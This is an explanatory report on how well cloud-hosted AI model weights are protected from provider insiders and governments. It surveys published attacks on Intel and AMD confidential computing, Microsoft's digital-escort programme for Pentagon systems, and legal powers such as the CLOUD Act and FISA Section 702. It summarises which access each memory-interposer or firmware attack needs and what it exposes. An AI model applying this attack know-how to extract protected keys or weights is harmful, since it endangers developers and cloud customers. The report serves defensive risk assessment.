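Confidential computing leaves the servers in the provider's physical possession. Researchers have defeated several of its protections by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory hardware, so a technician who cannot log in to a confidential machine may still be a threat.

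## How far does confidential computing hold when the attacker works for the provider?

Confidential computing should keep a host's administrators out of a customer's memory. But an attacker inside the provider may also be able to change the firmware that starts the server, or open its case. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers have published attacks at each of these levels of access. These results come from the researchers' own tests, not from known thefts.

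### Attacks that require opening the server

Four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker fits between a memory module and its slot. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared in autumn 2025 and worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), which sells test equipment, put the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, attacked SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, by reading encrypted data on its way to memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, went further by redirecting memory addresses. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that this gave them access to any SGX-protected memory and broke attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says the device cost less than 50 euros.

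SGX matters less for model weights than TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and focus on TDX.

The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, works against TDX and the DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully patched Intel server and could use it to sign reports for machines that had no protection. On a recent AMD processor, they extracted a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to a news report quoted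 by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

TEE.fail also affected GPU attestation. It presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if the GPU were in the attacking machine, and two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, accepted that machine while it ran their work unprotected. A key service that relied on the same checks could have released the key to a developer's weights to such a machine. The other attacks in this section target the main processor, but they also matter for GPU servers because the virtual machine that receives the key usually runs on that processor.

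The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the latest of the four. DDRop costs under $200 and requires control of the server's software and brief access to its hardware. It stops some updates from reaching memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On TDX, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and switched on its debug mode, though they showed these two results only in TDX's default mode, not in its stricter optional mode. They also overwrote the measurement that proves which software started, so a machine they controlled could pass as a trusted one. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD is more limited. The team has published the hardware design and attack code, so a future attacker would not need to repeat the engineering.

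All four attacks are possible because of a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. The encrypted value depends on three things:

encrypted value = E(key, address, data).

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times, so an observer can recognise it. An old value also still decrypts correctly, because the encryption doesn't depend on when the processor wrote it. Intel's earlier design for desktop processors avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version handles up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

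### Attacks that require only software

Someone who controls the host's software can attempt other attacks without entering the building. Four that researchers published in 2026 all concern AMD processors.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that a host administrator could run their own code inside a confidential virtual machine. The researchers, from the CISPA institute in Germany, also showed that the administrator could recover a private encryption key. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates to its processors' internal software (microcode) in July and October 2025, before the disclosure.

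The Fabricked attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, requires control of both the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server. According to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware), the attack worked every time, giving the researchers full access to a protected machine's memory and letting them forge attestation reports. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

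In November 2026, an ETH Zurich team published Mior, an attack that achieved much the same result through a different flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on one recent AMD processor. The attacker also needs a device such as a graphics card, which is probably no obstacle on a GPU server.

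Skyfall, an attack that another team from ETH Zurich and Google published the same week, requires only control of the hypervisor. It recovers data left behind inside the processor, and in a test it exposed a disk-encryption key. The researchers had changed the virtual machine for the test so that it paused at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could use a known technique instead.

Even a slow leak of this kind could endanger the weights, because an insider who already had the encrypted file would need only the short key to decrypt it.

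| Attack | Hardware | Access required | What it exposed | Chip makers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Hands on the server | Attestation keys | Outside Intel's threat model |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Hands on the server; under €50 | SGX memory; SEV-SNP attestation | Outside Intel's threat model; a stricter mode helps on newer chips |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Hands on the server and kernel control; under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; a signing key on AMD; GPU attestation | Outside both companies' threat models |
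| DDRop | The same, DDR5 | Brief hands-on access and software control; under $200 | Memory and launch measurement on TDX; less on AMD | Outside both companies' threat models |
| StackWarp | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Control of the host | A private key; control inside the virtual machine | Microcode updates, 2025 |
| Fabricked | AMD Zen 5; updates also for Zen 3 and 4 | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Memory; forged attestation | Firmware updates |
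| Mior | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device | Memory; forged attestation | Update dated August 2026, more planned for December |
| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | Processor state; a disk-encryption key | Update dated August 2026, more planned for November |

Software attacks have hit Intel's TDX, although Intel doesn't appear in the last four rows. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists two from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler.

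### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

AMD fixed the four software attacks because its threat model, the list of attackers its design should resist, includes a hostile hypervisor and hostile start-up firmware. The list excludes people who tamper with the hardware. AMD says in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigations for that reason.

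Intel responded similarly to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, saying that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access. It had published these limits in 2021, and it declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's statement *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the later attack.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a customer mainly worried about a remote intruder or one dishonest engineer. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against physical attacks, points out that an interposer is useless to someone who cannot reach the machine, so guarded data centres resist these attacks better. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's software, so a technician with no login, like those in Microsoft's data centres, would need an accomplice or a stolen account.

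Physical security is much less satisfactory for a customer who worries about the machine's owner, since the guards work for the owner. The owner's managers can order one employee to fit a device and another to change the software. Chuang and colleagues advise that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud", where a TEE (trusted execution environment) is hardware-protected memory. This advice is little help to a developer that adopted confidential computing because it did not trust its cloud. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers consider attacks by rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement realistic, as well as tampering in the supply chain.

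Some software attacks are also outside the threat model. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* describes how a hypervisor can learn about a protected machine by monitoring its use of shared parts of the processor. AMD treats this as out of scope and advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret values. This is practical for a short encryption routine but harder for an entire inference program.

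### The attacker's machine may be somewhere else

An attacker who extracts a key from one genuine Intel machine, perhaps one he bought, can use it to forge attestation reports for any other. With such a key, a provider's employee could try to pass off an unprotected server as a protected one without touching any hardware at work.

Attestation also identifies software but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing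 for WhatsApp, among other systems.

A developer can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to processors on its approved list. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. TEE Anchor proposes that the organisation running a machine endorse it, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting location checks or processor lists. These measures work well against a thief with a server at home but do little against the provider, because its machines are already where they should be.

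### Old firmware that still passes

An unpatched processor can still produce a genuine attestation report. The report includes version numbers for the processor's security firmware and microcode, but a key service that checks only the signature and the customer's own software will accept an old version. Customers therefore need to set minimum versions and raise them when a new vulnerability is disclosed.

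Developers also depend on others to install the updates. For the Mior attack, AMD planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December 2026, after the attack became public. Server makers then have to prepare their own updates, and the provider has to install them. A developer that refuses all vulnerable machines in the meantime may have nowhere to run its model.

Even an attestation report that shows current firmware may not be trustworthy. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. Someone who holds that secret could plausibly sign a report claiming the latest firmware, whatever the machine is running.

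### When the provider also checks the machine

Many customers have a checking service examine the hardware's report for them. The service issues a token if the machine passes. Cloud providers offer such services, and their key services can accept the tokens directly, so this is the easiest arrangement to set up.

A provider that also runs the service that checks whether its machines are protected could change that service to pass an unprotected machine. It could then take a customer's weights without breaking AMD's or Intel's hardware protections. An employee acting alone would find this harder, because he would have to get the change past the provider's code reviewers.

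The customer can instead verify the original report on its own computers, using the chip maker's certificates. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, cites public tools for this from the company Confidential.ai. The customer must also know the correct measurements. The provider often supplies the firmware that starts the virtual machine, so the customer should ask for the firmware's source code and a way to reproduce its measurement. Even then, a customer of AWS's Nitro Enclaves relies on AWS, which signs the reports.

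### Flaws in the protected software, and what leaks out

The host supplies almost everything that enters a confidential virtual machine, including files and network traffic. Insecure Despite Proven Updated calls the boundary between them a historically "primary attack surface". A bug in the developer's inference software might let an attacker take control of it with a malformed file. The attestation report would still be correct, because the hardware measured the program before the file arrived. Keeping the protected software small reduces this risk, but model-serving software tends to be large.

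The host can still observe the size and timing of encrypted traffic, but these mostly reveal information about users, such as when they send requests and roughly how long the answers are. Patterns in encrypted memory are a greater danger to weights. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that used them to extract model weights. AMD's newer processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail got around this with physical access, and Mior worked with the feature switched on.

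### Which insiders could attempt which attacks?

| Insider | What he could attempt | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Support engineer without control of a host | None of the eight attacks | Keeping host permissions away from support staff |
| Remote engineer who controls a host | StackWarp or Skyfall on unpatched machines; observing timing and traffic; exploiting flaws in the protected software | Minimum firmware versions; hosts without a login; small protected programs |
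| Remote engineer who can also install altered start-up firmware | Fabricked or Mior on unpatched machines | The same, plus independent review and signing of firmware |
| Technician without a login | Fitting an interposer, but not completing TEE.fail or DDRop alone | Escorts, cameras and inspection of servers after repairs |
| Technician and engineer together | The physical attacks, on hardware they affect | Stricter memory modes where available; separating the two jobs |
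| The provider as a company | All of these, and changing its own checking service | Checks on the customer's own systems; protections that depend on more than one vendor |

Intel recommends its stricter memory mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode does not fully protect against TEE.fail, which affected the same processors by reading memory rather than redirecting it. For StackWarp, the researchers suggested turning off hyperthreading, which lets a processor core run two tasks at once, on hosts with especially sensitive virtual machines.

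A developer can also limit what an attacker would gain from a forged report. Its key service could release the weights key only when the developer has just started a server, and raise an alarm at any other request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping that service offline between loads, which would give a forger fewer chances to request the key. Neither measure protects the weights after a legitimate machine has loaded them. A technician and an engineer working together could still attack that machine directly.

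## Do rules on citizenship, clearance and location keep the wrong staff out?

An insider needs a job, or a colleague's account, that gives access. Governments and some large customers therefore try to control who gets the jobs, with rules on citizenship, residence, background checks and sometimes who owns the provider. Microsoft worked around the US Defense Department's rules for nearly ten years.

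### What the rules require

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Defense Department's IT agency, sorts cloud services into impact levels by the sensitivity of the data they hold. The staffing limits below come from the January 2025 edition of its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*.

Level 2 holds public information, and people of any nationality may work on it. Levels 4 and 5 hold sensitive but unclassified information, some of which directly supports military operations. Only US citizens, US nationals and "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents, may access this data or the systems that process it. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and is open only to citizens. DISA's reason for caution, which would apply to any cloud, is that a provider's employees typically have no approval to see customers' data but "can potentially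 gain access to the information through their duties".

The term "US person" comes from export controls on military technology, which treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even in the United States. A defence contractor that keeps such data in a cloud therefore has to consider the nationality of the provider's engineers as well as the location of the servers.

Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme that has assessed cloud services since 2011. Its personnel controls require a provider to rate each job by risk and set screening criteria for the people who fill it.

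European customers often want to keep American staff out. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It promised that only employees who live and work in the EU would run it, and that it would gradually move to using only EU citizens. Microsoft is less strict in its ordinary European regions. Under Data Guardian, announced in June 2025, engineers outside Europe can still connect remotely, but staff living in Europe must approve and monitor the connection.

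Google and Microsoft also let locally owned companies run their technology. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. Local ownership changes whom the staff answer to and, to some extent, which governments can give them orders.

Data Guardian depends on a local employee understanding what a remote engineer is doing. Microsoft had relied on the same idea for US military data since about 2016.

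### How the digital escorts worked

The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. Microsoft had many engineers in India, China and the European Union, and the citizenship rule barred them from levels 4 and 5. Indy Crowley, who represented Microsoft in talks with federal officials, recalled that the Defense Department had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud. He thought the extra labour costs would make the cloud too expensive for the government. He called hiring Americans with security clearances to supervise the foreign engineers "the path of least resistance". A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the plan as too risky.

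An engineer, who might be in China, took on each support ticket and met a "digital escort" in the United States on a Microsoft Teams call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. The engineer never logged in, so Microsoft could say that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems".

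The escorts had the access but often lacked the knowledge to judge the commands. In January 2025 Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised for escorts at wages starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a secret-level clearance, and specific technical skills were only preferred. One of its escorts said the team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort told ProPublica.

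Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system and defends it, conceded the same point, so it doesn't rest only on an anonymous employee with a grievance, who might exaggerate. If someone ran a malicious script under a harmless name such as "fix_servers.sh", he wrote, the escorts "would have no idea". He said their main job was to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and their presence meant that there was a recording and a witness. He also thought that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

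Microsoft replied that it trained the escorts, that a US-based employee reviewed requests through its internal Lockbox process, and that automated code reviews also provided protection. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Microsoft declined to explain how the Lockbox review worked, so outsiders can't judge how well it made up for the escorts' lack of expertise.

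The use of escorts came from older federal guidance on repairs inside restricted offices, which required the escorts to be "technically qualified". Microsoft adopted the practice, but many of its escorts lacked the technical qualifications to recognise an attack.

### What the Pentagon knew

Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. But according to ProPublica, a DISA spokesperson asked more than three dozen colleagues about digital escorts and found nobody who knew of them. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of them either.

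ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to DISA, dated 28 February 2025. Microsoft explained, about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan under the heading "Escorted Access", that a screened operator would accompany any unscreened person who needed access. ProPublica reported that Microsoft did not explain that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. The plan did not mention China. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the firm it paid to assess its compliance, but not directly to federal officials.

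The omissions probably helped the practice escape notice. But DISA could see from the plan that unscreened people were getting supervised access to sensitive systems, and nobody seems to have asked who they were. Sherman called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had also warned a Defense Department hotline and members of Congress about the programme. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, then closed the case that August and referred it to the agency's management. Schiller also believed conspiracy theories about the programme that ProPublica could not substantiate, which may have made his accurate claims easier to dismiss.

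### What changed after the story

Three days after ProPublica published its investigation, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using China-based engineers to support the Defense Department's cloud. The following week, it confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves civilian agencies. Customers of that cloud included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations. Microsoft indicated that it would end China-based support there too.

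AWS and Oracle told ProPublica that they did not use staff in China for federal customers. Google said it had no escort programme and that the staff supporting its sensitive government systems met the official requirements on location, citizenship and clearance.

In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, this was a milder step than a notice that can lead to a contract being terminated. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit of the programme and an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had compromised national security.

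The Pentagon set new terms for cloud providers in September. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*, only staff from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they give access to. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

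These terms did not rule out escorted foreign engineers, although Hegseth had written in July that foreigners should "NEVER" maintain the department's systems. His office had already told ProPublica that such support might be "an acceptable risk" if the engineer could only view the system, depending partly on the engineer's country.

Congress turned the ban into law in December 2025. ProPublica reported that the law denies people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), the ban applies even under supervision by a US citizen and also covers receiving information from the systems. An earlier House proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), listed information to be protected, including system configurations and network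 architecture. An engineer who only watches an escort's screen could learn a good deal about both.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Seattle would lose access only under the first description, and an American working from Shanghai only under the second.

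No public evidence shows that an escorted engineer stole data or planted malicious code. In 2026, the Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because the escorts entered the commands themselves. If the older logs did not record who had written those commands, investigators would have struggled to trace a theft to a particular engineer. The December law also requires the department to brief Congress on security incidents and how well its controls work, first by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years, but those briefings may never become public.

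### What screening can and cannot do

The strongest argument for excluding staff in China is that the government there can order them to cooperate, without needing to bribe them. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. Erickson objected that he had no reason to suspect colleagues because of their country, which is fair to the engineers but does not address this danger. His is a better objection to excluding people by citizenship when they live beyond that government's reach, although it can still put pressure on them through relatives at home.

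Background checks reduce the risk from people with obvious warning signs, if the employer acts on those signs. Opexus gave the Akhter brothers access despite its checks, and the Navy sailors whom RAND cites had passed military vetting. Screening also does little against an outsider who takes over an account. DISA's January 2025 guide described a requirement for administrators at level 5 to log in with a strong hardware credential, but said the department was not enforcing it on cloud providers' staff.

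Staffing rules are also weak protection against code written by the people they exclude. Crowley said he once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had worked on the products of other government suppliers, such as IBM, and the official couldn't say for certain. He was defending Microsoft's use of foreign engineers, but the exchange also shows a limit of citizenship rules. A cloud region run entirely by Americans may use software written by a worldwide workforce, so an engineer who could never log in to the region might still write an update that its staff install.

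The December law covers "indirect access", but it is arguable whether writing a shared update counts. The European sovereign clouds S3NS and Bleu have a similar weakness. They can delay and inspect updates from Google and Microsoft, but a small local team will have trouble finding a deliberate flaw in a large body of code it didn't write.

Banning foreign engineers from live sessions still helps, because code normally gets a colleague's review before release, whereas an escort might be the only person to see a live command before it runs. An escort who doesn't understand the commands adds little protection, whatever his citizenship.

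Qualified escorts would fix this, but they bring back the cost that Microsoft was trying to avoid, because someone who understands a storage system well enough to spot a malicious repair could often do the repair himself. Erickson said that only people who worked on an underlying cloud service had the knowledge to fix it, so a government region that excludes some of them may wait longer for repairs. The requirements are still growing. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) reports that the latest edition of DISA's guide has more questions for providers about personnel and access, and that compliance depends partly on investigations and clearances that providers don't control.

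A foreign intelligence service could also identify potential recruits more easily in a small pool. ProPublica's researcher used mostly LinkedIn profiles to list more than 100 people connected with escorting, most of whom had recently left the military.

Local staff can also have competing loyalties. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) describes an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Azure. According to the Guardian, the investigation examined whether Microsoft's Israeli employees felt divided between the company and the military. Microsoft has since announced a review of how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A customer in the same country may find such ties reassuring, but a foreign AI developer with weights in that region may not.

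### Do any of these rules cover model weights?

The Defense Department sets staffing limits according to the sensitivity of its data, not whether a file contains a model. If a developer runs a model on a level 5 service, the same limits apply to the staff who operate the systems holding its weights. A developer that rents machines in an ordinary commercial region gets this protection only if its contract provides it.

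Export controls came closer to covering weights directly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The December 2025 defence law also requires security standards for AI systems the defence department buys. GovWin IQ's summary of this part of the law mentions supply-chain risks but no limits on operators' nationality.

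A developer that wants similar limits in its own contract should cover what engineers can see as well as what they can do. View-only access would stop a foreign engineer from copying a terabyte of weights, but not from writing down a data key that appeared on the escort's screen. A 32-byte key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, though the engineer would also need the encrypted file to use it.

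## What can a government compel a cloud provider to hand over?

Staff nationality and clearance rules do not prevent a provider from complying with a court order, because a vetted employee can carry it out. A government might demand a copy of data the provider holds, a key that decrypts data, or a change to the provider's software that would let the government collect data it cannot read now. American law is clearest about demands for copies, while British law is more explicit about software changes.

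### American warrants for data stored abroad

American investigators can obtain a customer's files with a warrant under the Stored Communications Act if a judge finds probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. Microsoft once refused to produce emails it had stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not reach them, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, Congress then made the location of the data irrelevant by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Court dismissed the case as moot the following month.

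The central rule, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, is that a provider must disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out that Congress did not define those words. A file in an ordinary storage bucket is plainly within the provider's control, but it is less clear whether a provider controls data that it could read only by rewriting its own software.

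The Act gives providers one ground for challenging a demand. Within 14 days, a provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States, and that complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to sign such agreements. If the country has no such agreement, a provider can argue comity, the principle that courts should take other countries' laws into account. The statutory ground does not cover an American developer that keeps its weights in a European data centre, because the developer is a US person.

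The customer may not know about any of this, because a judge can forbid the provider to tell anyone about a warrant if disclosure would probably endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or seriously harm the investigation. The judge also decides how long the order lasts. Lockboxes and access logs have exceptions for legal demands because of these orders.

In some cases, investigators could use a warrant to request model weights from a cloud provider. For example, if an engineer stole a model and stored it in his own cloud account, the file would be evidence of a crime. A government that only wanted a competitor's model would have trouble showing probable cause.

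The law is less clear for managed model services. AWS literally possesses the copy of a model that it keeps in the Bedrock team's account. Because the model's maker cannot use that account, it is arguable whether the maker counts as the "customer" whose files the warrant requirement protects.

### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows surveillance without a separate court order for each target. A secret court approves the procedures for up to a year, and the intelligence agencies choose the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A provider that receives a directive must give the government "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to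 accomplish the acquisition" and keep the surveillance secret.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire. Providers can still challenge them before the court, which can still order a provider to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. In 2008, the court likewise enforced a directive issued under a predecessor law that had since expired.

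The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to revive the section through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably want to reform it, takes over. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether the bill would include the section.

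American companies count as US persons, so the agencies cannot lawfully target OpenAI or Anthropic under Section 702. They could target a foreign developer that rents American servers, but only for approved kinds of intelligence. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists four: counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. A state-backed laboratory might fall under "foreign governments", but an ordinary start-up probably would not. The approvals are classified, so outsiders cannot check how broadly the court interprets these categories.

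Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers more than messages. Apple's transparency report says a FISA order can also require photos and device backups stored in its cloud. The 2024 renewal widened the definition of a provider to include companies with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications, which could include a data-centre landlord as well as the cloud company renting the building.

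### When the demand is for a key

A provider that stores a usable key can be as helpful to investigators as one that stores the file. Forbes reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops during an investigation into suspected fraud in Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. The laptops were encrypted with BitLocker, which is built into Windows, and Microsoft had copies of the keys on its servers. Microsoft told Forbes that it receives about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never stored a key with it.

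Four months later, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told French deputies under oath that Microsoft does not disclose its customers' encryption keys or any way to get around their protection. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the Guam case unless she meant only business customers.

The laptop keys were different from the keys that protect weights in a cloud. With a customer-managed key, investigators could ask the provider for the decrypted file and would not need the key. With an external key manager, the provider could only remove its own layer of encryption and hand over any data key its services were using at the time. The government would have to demand the rest from the developer, which would then at least know about the demand.

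### When the demand is for changed software

In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government can force a company to weaken its own product. It is also unsettled, at least in public, whether the "assistance" that section 702 requires includes rewriting software.

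In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The Act's definition of an operator is broad enough to include cloud providers. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company can ask for a review, but it may not reveal that the notice exists without permission.

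The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a British government notice covering encrypted iCloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users that month instead of building a way in. In August, the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new notice limited to British users' data. Apple could withdraw the feature because customers could use iCloud without it. An AI developer whose provider withdrew confidential computing in one country would have to move its model or run it without that protection.

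China's laws are broader. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a French Senate report, quotes the duty of Chinese citizens and companies to "support, assist and cooperate" with intelligence work, inside and outside the country. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the security services technical support. Its Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a provider there could face an American warrant that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

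The last column of the table applies only if the developer encrypts its weights before uploading them and runs the key service on its own machines.

| Demand | Ordinary hosting | External key, ordinary machines | Attested confidential machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of what the provider holds | Readable weights | Encrypted file; readable weights from a running server's memory | Encrypted file; scrambled memory |
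| Keys | The key, or the decrypted file | The provider's own layer, and any data key in use | Nothing that opens the weights |
| Changed software | Whatever the changed service can read | The data key or the weights, the next time a server loads them | Nothing from an altered program that fails the check; possibly the weights, through altered firmware or tampered hardware |

If the model is in daily use, an external key is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it, and the developer's log would show only an ordinary load of the model.

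Attested machines are a much stronger obstacle, because a provider would have to defeat the hardware's protections or help someone else do so. A government could also approach the chip makers, whose keys sign the attestation reports. Nobody has publicly tested whether a court would order the provider or the chip makers to help.

### What the providers said under oath

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. heise's *Not sovereign* reports that he said he could not guarantee that data entrusted to Microsoft through UGAP, the body that buys for French schools and town halls, would never go to the US government without French consent. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data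 from US government access*, Microsoft also said that it resists unfounded demands, tries to redirect them to the customer, and had seen none affect a European company.

A committee of the lower house put similar questions to all three large providers on 13 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether a provider that had lost every appeal would be legally obliged to hand over French data. De Bilbao spoke of contesting demands in court and offered a written answer. Arnaud David of AWS said the case had never arisen. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud answered most directly, saying that the company cooperates when a judge asks, whether the judge is American, French or Chilean. Chatelain took the other two answers to mean yes.

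The figures they gave are difficult to compare:

- **Microsoft** said it had never given foreign authorities data from European public bodies, and had one case involving a private company in the past three years. Either that case came after the 2025 hearing, or the earlier answer was incomplete, or the two answers covered different customers.
- **AWS** said that no demand had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. David said the count included secret demands.
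- **Google** said its FISA figures appear only as a range, "from 0 to 500", because American law forbids anything more exact. It also receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80% of them. It did not separate business customers from people with ordinary Google accounts.

Philippe Latombe, the committee's chairman, doubted that a company could publish an exact count of demands it must keep secret. His objection applies most strongly to AWS's count of zero. Even if that count were right, it would be of little use to an American AI developer because it covers customers outside the United States.

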